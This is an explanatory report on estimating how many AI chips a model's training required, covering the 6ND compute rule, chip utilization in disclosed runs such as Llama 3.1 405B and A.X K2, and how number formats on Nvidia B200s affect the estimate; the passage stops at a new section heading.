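# Checking declared AI chip stocks against the compute a model needed

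## The basic sum from training operations to chips

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A large model takes so many operations that its developer spreads the work over thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and runs them for weeks or months. Each chip has a known top speed, so someone without access to the data centre can use the number of operations to estimate the chip time, and therefore the number of chips, that a training run needed.

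Governments have reasons to want that estimate. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and some proposals for international agreements on AI would have states declare the chips they hold. In either case, a verifier may find that a released model does not fit the stated number of chips. Such suspicions are already common. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior US official said in February that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported numerical traces of Blackwell hardware in six models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies. These traces are evidence about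 the type of chip, but estimating how many chips a model needed is a separate task that starts with the number of training operations.

### Counting the operations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. For each token, the computer multiplies incoming values by the parameters and adds up the products, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP. This calculation, called the forward pass, produces the model's prediction of the next token.

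Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the guess. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, gives the count for a single layer with n parameters. The forward pass costs 2n FLOP per token. On the way back, the computer first calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs in order to correct the layer before, and this costs another 2n. It then calculates how the error depends on the layer's own weights, for 2n more. The total is 6n, and adding up all the layers over all the tokens gives

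training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This 6ND rule goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who needed a common measure for training runs of very different sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used the same reckoning.

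The rule leaves out part of the cost of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. That part grows with the length of the text and has no parameters of its own. Kaplan and colleagues treat it as minor if the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it) is greater than a twelfth of the text length in tokens. For the models in the GPT-3 paper, it was usually under 10% of the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵. However, Meta used texts of around 8,000 tokens for most of the training, and a developer that trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would need the detailed calculation. The omission always makes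 the estimate too low, which favours the developer.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which affects what N should count. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. N should include only the parameters used for each token, called the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 50 billion. Using the full trillion in the formula would overstate the compute twentyfold and make more chips seem to be missing.

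### What a weights file shows

Anyone can find N once a developer publishes a model's weights. Most public models come in a format called safetensors, whose file opens with a header that lists every block of numbers with its type and shape. *Metadata Parsing*, from Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, shows how a short script can fetch the header without downloading the rest. The listing for BLOOM, an open model, totals 176,247,271,424 values. The total can exceed N, because a file can also hold numbers that training never changes. The listing for GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, has about 185 million 8-bit integers beside its 20.6 billion 16-bit values. The shapes also show the number and size of any experts, and the configuration published with the weights shows how many experts each token uses. A developer would struggle to misstate any of this, since other people run the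 model from the same files.

The number of training tokens cannot be worked out from a model's size on disk, which is the same after one trillion tokens as after thirty trillion. Researchers have had some success in recovering other facts about training data from weights, but not the number of tokens. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each kind of source, but not the total amount. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) looks for data that would have had the same effect as the original, and assumes the number of training steps is known.

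So D has to come from the developer or from an assumption, and even specialists use assumptions. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, includes a chart of training compute. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5, it used the 36 trillion tokens reported for the previous generation, Qwen3. Any error in D changes the chip estimate in proportion, so a token count that is twice too high doubles the estimate.

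Repeated data can cause a much larger error. D counts a token each time it goes through the model, so if a developer trains on the same data several times, D is the size of the dataset multiplied by the number of passes, or epochs. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act, gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 epochs on 61 billion tokens of text. That comes to about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A verifier who knew only the size of the dataset and assumed one epoch would estimate about 10²¹ FLOP.

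After pretraining on bulk text, developers usually fine-tune a model on selected examples and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Writing an answer takes only forward passes, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts as two FLOP per parameter per token for this kind of training. Learning from the answer takes more compute, as does running any separate model that scores it. Outsiders rarely know how many answers a model wrote. *Limite 1B* leaves reinforcement learning out of its own total, and the stages it counts for other developers' models vary with what those developers disclosed.

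Official definitions of training compute do not remove the difficulty, because they were not written for counting chips. For the most capable models, the European Commission wants developers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they discard. It lets them leave out failed experiments, evaluations, the training of separate reward models, and the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory. These all occupy chips, so a developer could report its training compute correctly under the Commission's guidelines and still have used far more chip time than the reported compute would require.

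If a developer keeps the weights private, N is missing as well. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, describes a fallback, which is to fit a curve of benchmark scores against compute for models whose training compute is known, then read off the compute that matches the new model's scores. This is a weak basis for an accusation because a developer with unusually efficient methods would get high scores with little compute, and the curve would overestimate how many operations it ran.

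### From operations to chips

A chip's peak speed is the most FLOP per second it can deliver on paper. Real training falls well short of that, since chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilization is the fraction achieved, meaning the model's useful FLOP per second divided by the peak. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for typical large runs, and Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%. With these two quantities the conversion takes two lines:

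chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

chips = chip-hours ÷ hours of running

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in it.

Suppose a model needed 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach that level after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Suppose also that each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 for 16-bit calculations (formats with fewer bits allow a higher peak). At 40% utilization, one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Dividing 10²⁵ by that hourly figure gives about 6.9 million chip-hours. A 90-day run lasts 2,160 hours, so it needs about 3,200 chips.

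The chip-hours are the firmer of the two results, because the number of chips depends on how long training takes. The same 6.9 million chip-hours would keep 4,800 chips busy for 60 days, or 2,400 chips for 120. A developer that had declared only 1,000 chips could still have trained the model, in about 290 days. A verifier can therefore call a declared stock too small only if the training time was limited. Sometimes known dates set that limit, for instance when a developer releases a model five months after the chips it used came on the market. Otherwise the verifier has to rely on how long training runs usually take. Erben and colleagues report that leading runs usually last two to four months and that researchers think runs of more than a year are unlikely. Under the example's assumptions, training for a full year would take about 800 chips. A declared stock below that would be hard to explain,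 while one of 1,500 would be unusual but possible.

### Two estimates that can check each other

The conversion also works in reverse, so training compute can be estimated from hardware time as well as by counting operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes both methods. The operation-counting method multiplies the FLOP of one forward pass by three, to include the backward pass, and then by the number of training examples and the number of epochs. For language models, this is the 6ND rule in another form. The hardware-time method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization.

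Epoch's example of the hardware-time method is Image GPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. OpenAI said the largest version took roughly 2,500 days of training on a single Nvidia V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch had to guess both the utilization and the number format, which determines the chip's peak speed. Because the method can require such guesses, Epoch prefers to count operations when it has the information.

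The two methods are useful to a verifier because they share no inputs. One uses parameters and tokens, while the other uses chips, days, peak speed and utilization. A mistake about tokens doesn't affect the hardware estimate, so agreement between the two estimates is some evidence for both. Epoch AI tried both methods on a handful of models and found that the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators ask developers for both estimates. They regard a difference of a factor of two as ordinary and one of more than ten as evidence of non-compliance. A developer that declared only one in five of its chips would create a fivefold difference, which falls between those thresholds.

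The two estimates can also easily lose their independence. The numerator of utilization is the model's useful FLOP, which a developer normally calculates from an operation count such as 6ND. If a verifier puts the developer's utilization figure into the hardware formula, the result is the same operation count, whether or not the token figure behind it was true. The verifier needs a utilization estimate from another source, such as the range for similar runs. A developer could also supply false token and chip figures that agree with each other. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing the two estimates would not expose this, and they suggest looking at energy use and at the records of the cloud companies that rent out chips.

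One of the European Commission's examples shows how the cross-check can reveal a problem. Its "Model H" has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilization and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It does not try the other method, but dividing that figure by 6 × 10⁹ gives about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the highest count for any other model in the guidelines' annex. More likely, utilization was far below 50%, or the chip-hours covered other work as well. This doesn't suggest hidden hardware, since the declared chip time is more than the training seems to have needed. But a verifier who assumed 50% utilization for such a developer when calculating chips from tokens would expect far too few chips and could miss a real shortfall.

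### What to compare the answer with

The result is most often compared with the developer's published account, usually a technical paper or the description posted with the model. The developer chooses what goes into it and may describe only the final training run. Many developers publish nothing useful. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and for more than 40% found no sign of even which company's chips the developer had used. When the sum gives a higher figure than the published account, the first explanations to consider are a wrong assumption in the sum and an incomplete account. Concealment is also possible, but the gap alone is poor evidence of it.

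A licensed stock is the number of chips that a buyer may lawfully have received under export licences. This number comes from a government, so the developer cannot misstate it. If a training run needed more chips than the licensed stock, the rest may have been smuggled, but the developer may also have rented chips abroad or bought chips that need no licence. Lawfully imported chips may also no longer be where they should be. Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. If the licensed stock is zero, the sum hardly matters, because even one chip exceeds it.

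A treaty declaration would be a state's formal statement to other states of all the chips it holds. No such agreement is in force for AI chips. The nearest precedent is a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, that required companies to report computing clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, that is 100,000 chips, about thirty times the cluster in the example above, so a developer could have trained a model at the AI Act's threshold on a cluster far too small to report. A state that signs a declaration vouches that it is complete, while a company publishing a technical paper makes no such promise, so the same shortfall would count more heavily against the state.

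The sum gives the number of chips one training run required, not the total a company owns or rents. Developers also use chips to serve customers, train other models and test designs they later abandon, and Epoch AI recommends leaving those test runs out of a model's training compute. The check can therefore show that a declared stock is too small, but it can't confirm that the declaration is complete. A developer that declared 5,000 chips and kept another 50,000 undeclared at a different site would still pass the check for a model that needed 3,200.

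## Utilization in two disclosed runs, Llama 3.1 405B and A.X K2

The chip estimate depends heavily on utilization, which nobody can determine from a finished model. A few developers have published the hardware, duration and token count of a run, which are enough to calculate its utilization. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), which is old but remains one of the best-documented large runs. The South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom did so in August 2026 for A.X K2, a mixture-of-experts model trained on newer chips.

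### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens using up to 16,384 H100s. It gives the training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the 6ND count. The paper does not give the total chip time, but Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, which covers all three model sizes, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model.

That is 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. An H100's peak in 16-bit calculations is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which makes the utilization over the whole run about 35%.

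Meta reports higher utilization, at 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in a late stage with very long texts. These figures cover only the time when training steps were running, whereas the 35% also counts the hours the chips spent restarting, waiting or repeating lost work. Meta says useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. At exactly 90%, utilization of 41% during training would average 37% over the whole period.

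The other two points may come from a difference in how operations are counted. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for the same model give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for each text of 8,192 tokens. That is about 9% more than 6ND, presumably because it includes attention, and it would raise the whole-run figure to 38%. If Meta also counted attention when it measured utilization, lost time and the different counts explain nearly all of the gap. A verifier who counts operations with 6ND should still use 35%, because that figure was calculated the same way. The 35% could also be a little low, since Meta does not state whether the 30.84 million hours include fine-tuning.

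Meta's paper lists the interruptions over 54 days of training, which it calls a snapshot. The whole run would have taken about 78 days, the time 16,384 chips need to use up 30.84 million chip-hours. Epoch AI, among others, has taken the 54 days as the length of the run, and a verifier who did the same would calculate a utilization of 50%.

### A.X K2

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, pretrained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SK Telecom used 512 Nvidia B200 chips for approximately 70 days, or 860,000 chip-hours, so each chip averaged 5.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 1.5 times the H100 average for Llama. But the B200's 16-bit peak is 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so utilization was only 23%. SK Telecom trained mostly in an 8-bit format, which has twice the peak, and utilization measured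 against the 8-bit peak was 12%.

The 70-day figure appears twice in the report, first as the plan from which the engineers worked out their compute budget and later as the actual duration of the finished run. SK Telecom gives the same round number both times, and there is no chip-hour total or measured utilization to check it against. Utilization would be 27% if the run took 60 days and 20% if it took 80.

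One reason for the low figure is recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so a developer can discard them and recalculate them when needed. SK Telecom did this for every layer, which repeats the whole forward pass and adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The chips therefore performed about 8ND operations for a model that needed 6ND. If the repeated operations are counted, the chips ran at about 31% of their 16-bit peak.

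This second measure is hardware utilization, which a verifier should not confuse with the model utilization in the chip formula. For PaLM, a Google model that ran on 6,144 of Google's own chips, *MLSYSIM* (2026) lists hardware utilization of 57.8% and model utilization of 46.2%, and attributes part of the gap to recomputation. Recomputation can still speed up training. SK Telecom found that the memory freed by recomputation let each chip handle larger batches, and that training went faster than with less recomputation and smaller batches. Meta needed no recomputation for texts of around 8,000 tokens.

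### What else slows the chips down

Llama was too large to fit on one chip, so Meta divided its layers into 16 stages on different chips. Each batch of text passes through the stages in pieces. The later stages sit idle until the first piece reaches them, and the idle share of time grows when the batch has fewer pieces. Other groups of chips process different text at the same time, and all the groups must combine their corrections to the weights at the end of each step. When Meta doubled the cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips without enlarging the total batch, each group had half as much text to process, and utilization fell from 43% to 41%.

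Mixture-of-experts models need more communication for each useful operation. The experts sit on different chips, so every layer sends each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collects the results. A chip whose experts receive more tokens can also delay the others. SK Telecom confined this traffic to groups of eight closely connected chips, but still dedicated 24 to 32 of each chip's processing units to it (a B200 has 148).

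Long texts also lower utilization. Meta had to divide each text of 131,072 tokens among 16 groups of chips, and the extra communication is part of the reason for the 38%. The drop was much steeper for Beam, Reflection's mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for ordinary pretraining, 13.7% for texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% for texts of 512,000. Reflection leaves attention out of its operation count, so some of that decline comes from uncounted work rather than idle time. The effect on a whole run is usually small, because developers save long texts for the end. Long texts made up about 4% of A.X K2's pretraining tokens.

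Failures cost time because the chips work in lockstep, and one faulty chip can stop all of them. Meta counted 466 interruptions in its 54 days, of which 419 were unplanned, or about one every three hours. Engineers limit the damage by regularly saving a copy of the model, a checkpoint, from which training can resume. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives a formula for the share of time lost:

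share lost = c ÷ t + g × λ × t ÷ 2

Here c is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, t the time between checkpoints, g the number of chips and λ the failure rate of one chip. Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second, which is the time the chips spend repeating work after a failure. Epoch AI puts the failure rate at one per 50,000 chip-hours and estimates that the Llama run lost 2.1% of its time, assuming a checkpoint every four minutes that took 2.5 seconds to save.

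The formula leaves out the restart, which can take far more time. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days and had to recover the job 103 times. The median recovery took about 10 minutes to reach the first new step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that counted towards the final model, partly because the cluster did other work for 1.7 days. After a set of fixes, the share rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps, so the earlier losses were largely avoidable.

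### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The highest figures come from benchmarks. Patel and Nishball (2025), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, published results from Nvidia's own H100 cluster in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*. Llama 3.1 405B ran at about 54% of the 16-bit peak on 576 to 2,304 chips, compared with Meta's 41% on 16,384. Better software probably accounts for much of the difference. New versions of Nvidia's software raised utilization from 34% to 54% during 2024 on a model the size of GPT-3, trained with 128 H100s. In an 8-bit format, Llama reached 43% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak.

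A benchmark also avoids most of the problems of a long run. The sample log in Nvidia's instructions covers 50 training steps in about 16 minutes, during which a failure is unlikely. Small clusters have a similar advantage. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports 56% utilization on 128 H100s in a training run of about five days. Utilization can't go much higher, because the same paper cites 7.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 80% of peak, as the most an H100 achieves when it only multiplies matrices.

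Longer runs have had lower utilization. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters that took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around 6 million hours on Nvidia's Grace-Hopper chips, which have about the same 16-bit peak as an H100. Those figures imply 32% utilization, but the hours exclude failures and downtime. The developers estimate that, with overheads included, the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, which would lower utilization to 21%. The *EngGPT2* (2026) run, on older A100 chips, also averaged about 21%, although its best stretches reached 31%.

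The broadest data come from Nvidia's engineers. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) measured utilization with on-chip counters that record how often the matrix-multiplication units are busy and how fast the clock runs. Across 608 training jobs by one of Nvidia's research groups, each using 8 to 5,888 H100s, utilization averaged 25%.

The counters also revealed errors in the utilization figures reported by the training software. The software reported 54% for one mixture-of-experts job, but its calculation used too large a size for the experts, and the corrected figure was 18%. Developers can make this mistake in good faith, so even an honest developer's utilization figure needs checking.

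There is less evidence on the newest hardware. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack that links 72 Blackwell chips. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that no one had yet completed a large training run on it, because the software was immature and the connections inside the rack kept failing. Developers have since run large training jobs on GB200s. Pedersen and colleagues followed one pretraining run on 6,144 GB200s for 711 hours, but they give its utilization only relative to its own average. For a smaller video-generation job on 256 GB200s, utilization was 26% according to the software and 34% according to the counters.

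Beam is the better guide to what utilization can be over a whole run on such racks. Reflection's 21% is the utilization at steady speed, and the slow climb after each restart brings the average down to 18%. Utilization calculated from 6ND over all the chip-hours in the 21.9 days is just 13%. The run's 6,144 chips were 64 of the 72 in each rack. Reflection kept the rest as spares that did minor jobs in the meantime, so the run tied up about 6,900 chips in total.

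### A range for a verifier

The table compares the four runs that have both an operation count and chip-hours available. The last column is the operation count divided by total chip time and by the chip's peak 16-bit throughput. The operation count is 6ND for every run except Apertus, which uses the developer's own count.

| Run | Chip | Training FLOP | Chip-hours | Utilization over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
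| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.8 million | 35% |
| Apertus 70B | Grace-Hopper | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 million, or 8.8 million with estimated overheads | 32%, or 21% |
| A.X K2 | B200 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.86 million | 23% |
| Beam | GB300 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 million | 13% |

The bottom of the range should be about 13%, since a well-funded developer recently did no better. The top should be higher than anything in the table, because a very good team might match the benchmarks. A run that trains at 54% of peak speed and is productive 90% of the time averages 49%. So 13–50% of the 16-bit peak is defensible for a whole run. The upper limit applies to training in 16-bit formats, as an 8-bit run can get more operations out of the same chip. Epoch AI's usual 30–50% would exclude both of the mixture-of-experts models, and Beam falls below even the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues allow.

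For A.X K2, this range gives between 240 and 920 chips over 70 days, and SK Telecom used 512. For the earlier example of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it gives about 2,600 chips at 50% utilization and 9,900 at 13%. A verifier who wants to show that a declared stock is too small has to use the 2,600 figure, because a developer can always say that its engineers were unusually good. If the developer had declared 3,700 chips, 6,200 would seem to be missing at 13% utilization, but 3,700 would have been enough if it trained as efficiently as Meta did in 2024.

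## Number formats and the several peak speeds of one Nvidia B200

The 13–50% utilization range is a share of the 16-bit peak speed, but many developers no longer train mainly in 16 bits. Nvidia's B200 has a different peak speed for each number format, and its 4-bit peak is four times its 16-bit peak. A verifier who assumes the wrong format can therefore misestimate the number of chips by a factor of up to four.

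### What fewer bits cost

A number format sets how many bits store each number. One bit gives the sign, some give the rough size (the exponent), and the rest give the digits. BF16, long the usual format for training, has 16 bits, with eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. It can hold very large and very small numbers, but only to two or three significant figures. For example, neighbouring BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. FP8 has eight bits, and the more precise of its two versions has a maximum of 448. FP4 has four bits, enough for only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

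Many numbers in a model are far smaller than 0.5, and FP4 alone would round them to zero. Nvidia's version of the format, NVFP4, avoids this by giving every 16 neighbouring numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. If the largest of the 16 is 0.12, the scale factor is about 0.02, because 0.12 is 6 × 0.02. A neighbour of 0.045 is 2.25 times the scale factor, which rounds to 2, so the chip calculates with 0.04. With the scale factor included, each number takes up 4.5 bits.

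The chip runs faster with shorter number formats because the circuits that multiply short numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on the chip, and the same wiring carries twice as many numbers at half the length. According to slides by Tirumala and Wong (2024) of Nvidia, each processing unit on a Blackwell chip can do 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick in BF16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4. Each step is two FLOP and a B200 has 148 units, so a BF16 peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s implies a clock of about 1.86 billion ticks a second. Units on chips from the previous generation, Hopper, such as the H100, do half as many steps per tick in BF16 and FP8 and don't support FP4 arithmetic.

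Some of the work has to stay in higher precision. A single training step changes each weight very little, and a low-precision format can round the change away. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect in BF16, where the next number up is about 1.008, so a thousand such additions would all be lost. Training software therefore keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits and makes lower-precision copies for the multiplications.

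Some layers also tolerate rounding less well than others. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers report that training broke down when they used FP4 for every linear layer, the layers that do most of the multiplying. They left 16% of those layers in BF16 for their main experiment, mostly near the end of the network, and kept attention in higher precision too. They also rounded the corrections from the backward pass at random. A value of 2.25 has a 75% chance of becoming 2 and a 25% chance of becoming 3, so the errors cancel out on average.

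### Dense and sparse speeds

Nvidia's Blackwell datasheet of October 2025 lists the B200's speed as 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16, 9 × 10¹⁵ in FP8 and 18 × 10¹⁵ in FP4. According to a footnote, these are sparse figures and the dense ones are half as high. The sparse figures apply when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. They are higher because they include the multiplications by zero, which the chip skips.

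Ordinary training has no such pattern of zeros, and the 6ND rule counts real operations for every active parameter. A verifier who used the sparse peak would get half the correct number of chips. If a developer trained a model with half its weights fixed at zero, Erben and colleagues would count only the other half in N.

The table applies the chip formula to 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilization, using the dense peaks.

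| Number format | Sparse figure (FLOP/s) | Dense peak (FLOP/s) | Chip-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 million | 1,630 |
| FP8 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 million | 820 |
| FP4 | 18 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 million | 410 |

The figures are easy to mix up because the datasheet for a server with eight B200s lists 72 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s twice, once as the dense FP4 speed and once as the sparse FP8 speed. The peak also depends on the system around the chip. In a GB200 rack, where each chip can draw up to 1,200 watts instead of 1,000, the dense peaks are 2.5, 5 and 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

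### Utilization in each format

The table assumes 35% utilization in every format, but results from MLPerf show that utilization falls as the format gets shorter. MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality.

In June 2025 Nvidia reported up to 1,960 trillion FLOP/s for the GB200 on Llama 3.1 405B. This must be the speed of one chip, although Nvidia attributed it to the 72-chip rack, because it is about 1% of a whole rack's BF16 peak. It is 78% of one chip's BF16 peak, 39% of its FP8 peak or 20% of its FP4 peak.

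The June announcement does not include the format. BF16 was unlikely because it would imply 78% utilization, close to the 80% that an H100 achieves when it only multiplies matrices. In a later post, Nvidia describes the GB200 results from that round as FP8 submissions, so the correct utilization is 39%.

For the next round, in November 2025, Nvidia switched to NVFP4 for all but the last few training steps. This doubled the chip's peak speed, but the same type of chip trained Llama 3.1 405B only about 1.4 times as fast, and part of that gain came from general software improvements. Utilization fell to roughly 27% of the FP4 peak.

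Smaller models have gained less. The cloud company Lambda compared the two formats on eight B200s with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* gives an average speedup of 13% for FP4 over FP8. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on another small language model, puts the gain from NVFP4 at about 20% over BF16, although a B200's FP4 peak is four times as high. The reason is that FP4 speeds up only some of the work. If a share s of the original training time goes to operations that become four times as fast, then

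new time ÷ old time = 1 − s + s ÷ 4

A 20% speedup makes the left side 0.83, so s is about 22%. On a B200, that would mean the remaining 78% of the time went to things FP4 does not speed up, such as attention, memory traffic and communication between chips.

Moving from BF16 to FP8 also less than doubles the speed. In the SemiAnalysis results for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, training reached 54% of the 16-bit peak and 43% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, so FP8 was about 1.6 times as fast. If a B200 run has 35% utilization in BF16 and gains as much from each switch as these benchmarks did, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2.2 million chip-hours in FP8 and 1.6 million in FP4. Chip-hours then differ by a factor of 2.2 between BF16 and FP4, while the peak speeds differ by a factor of four. These estimates are rough because both gains come from the same dense model, and mixture-of-experts models may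 gain less.

The 50% upper limit, the assumption most favourable to the developer, was for 16-bit training. Lower-precision formats raise it. After the same 10% allowance for lost time, Nvidia's FP8 result is 71% of the GB200's 16-bit peak and its FP4 result is 99%. At these rates, 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would plausibly take at least about 1,140 B200s in BF16, 810 in FP8 or 580 in FP4.

The declared chips determine which of these limits a verifier should use. A developer that declares only H100s can't explain a small stock by saying it trained in FP4, because the H100 gains no speed from that format. If the developer declares B200s, the verifier has to allow for FP4 unless there is evidence that the developer used another format.

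### How far 4-bit training has gone

By 2025 FP8 training was common, and DeepSeek had already used it for its V3 model. FP4 was still experimental. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens, the longest documented 4-bit run at the time. Nvidia also trained the same model in FP8 for comparison. The 4-bit model's prediction error was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. It scored about the same as the FP8 model on most tests, including MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% against 62.62%), but about three points lower on coding.

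The choice of 4-bit format can also change the number of operations needed for training. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, Nvidia compared NVFP4 with MXFP4, an industry format in which 32 numbers share a cruder scale factor. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to reach the same error, so a developer using it would need 36% more training operations for an equally good model. A verifier who guesses the token count from models trained in other formats will miss this difference, which the developer's own count already includes.

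Nvidia has since used NVFP4 on a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about nine times as much as for the 12-billion-parameter model and two-thirds of the AI Act's threshold. As of June 2026, Nvidia knew of no larger 4-bit run. To check whether FP4 was harming the model, Nvidia copied it at three points in training and trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens. The copies' prediction error differed from the FP4 run's by less than 0.4% on average.

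Nvidia sells the chips that make FP4 fast, so it has a reason to promote the format. But it published the model and the training recipe, so others can check the result and copy the method. A verifier can't dismiss a claim of 4-bit training on Blackwell chips as implausible, even for a model trained with close to 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers can also switch formats during a run. The Dory team trained in NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion tokens of a 6-trillion-token schedule and planned to use BF16 for the rest. If every token took the same number of operations, a 20% speedup over the first three-quarters would cut the chip time for the whole schedule by about 13%. Erben and colleagues recommend calculating each phase separately, using the peak speed for that phase's format.

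### What a released file's format shows

The number format of a weights file often differs from the one the developer used for the multiplications in training. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in FP4 and released the base model in BF16. This is normal because the software keeps higher-precision copies of the weights throughout training, and a developer can save the model from those. A verifier who assumed that a BF16 file meant BF16 training would overestimate the number of chips needed.

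The opposite mistake is to take an FP4 file as proof of FP4 training, which would make the chip estimate too low and could hide a real shortfall. An FP4 file is weak evidence of FP4 training because developers often round a finished model to fewer bits, a step called quantization, to make it cheaper to run. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of one model. Both solve 52.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and the largest loss on any test in the comparison is 2.4 percentage points. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* notes that leading open models now come as FP4 files, which nearly double the amount of text each chip can produce.

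A technical report is a better source if it includes the training format. Otherwise the verifier should calculate the result for every format the declared chips support and call the stock too small only if it falls short in all of them.

### Adding up different chips

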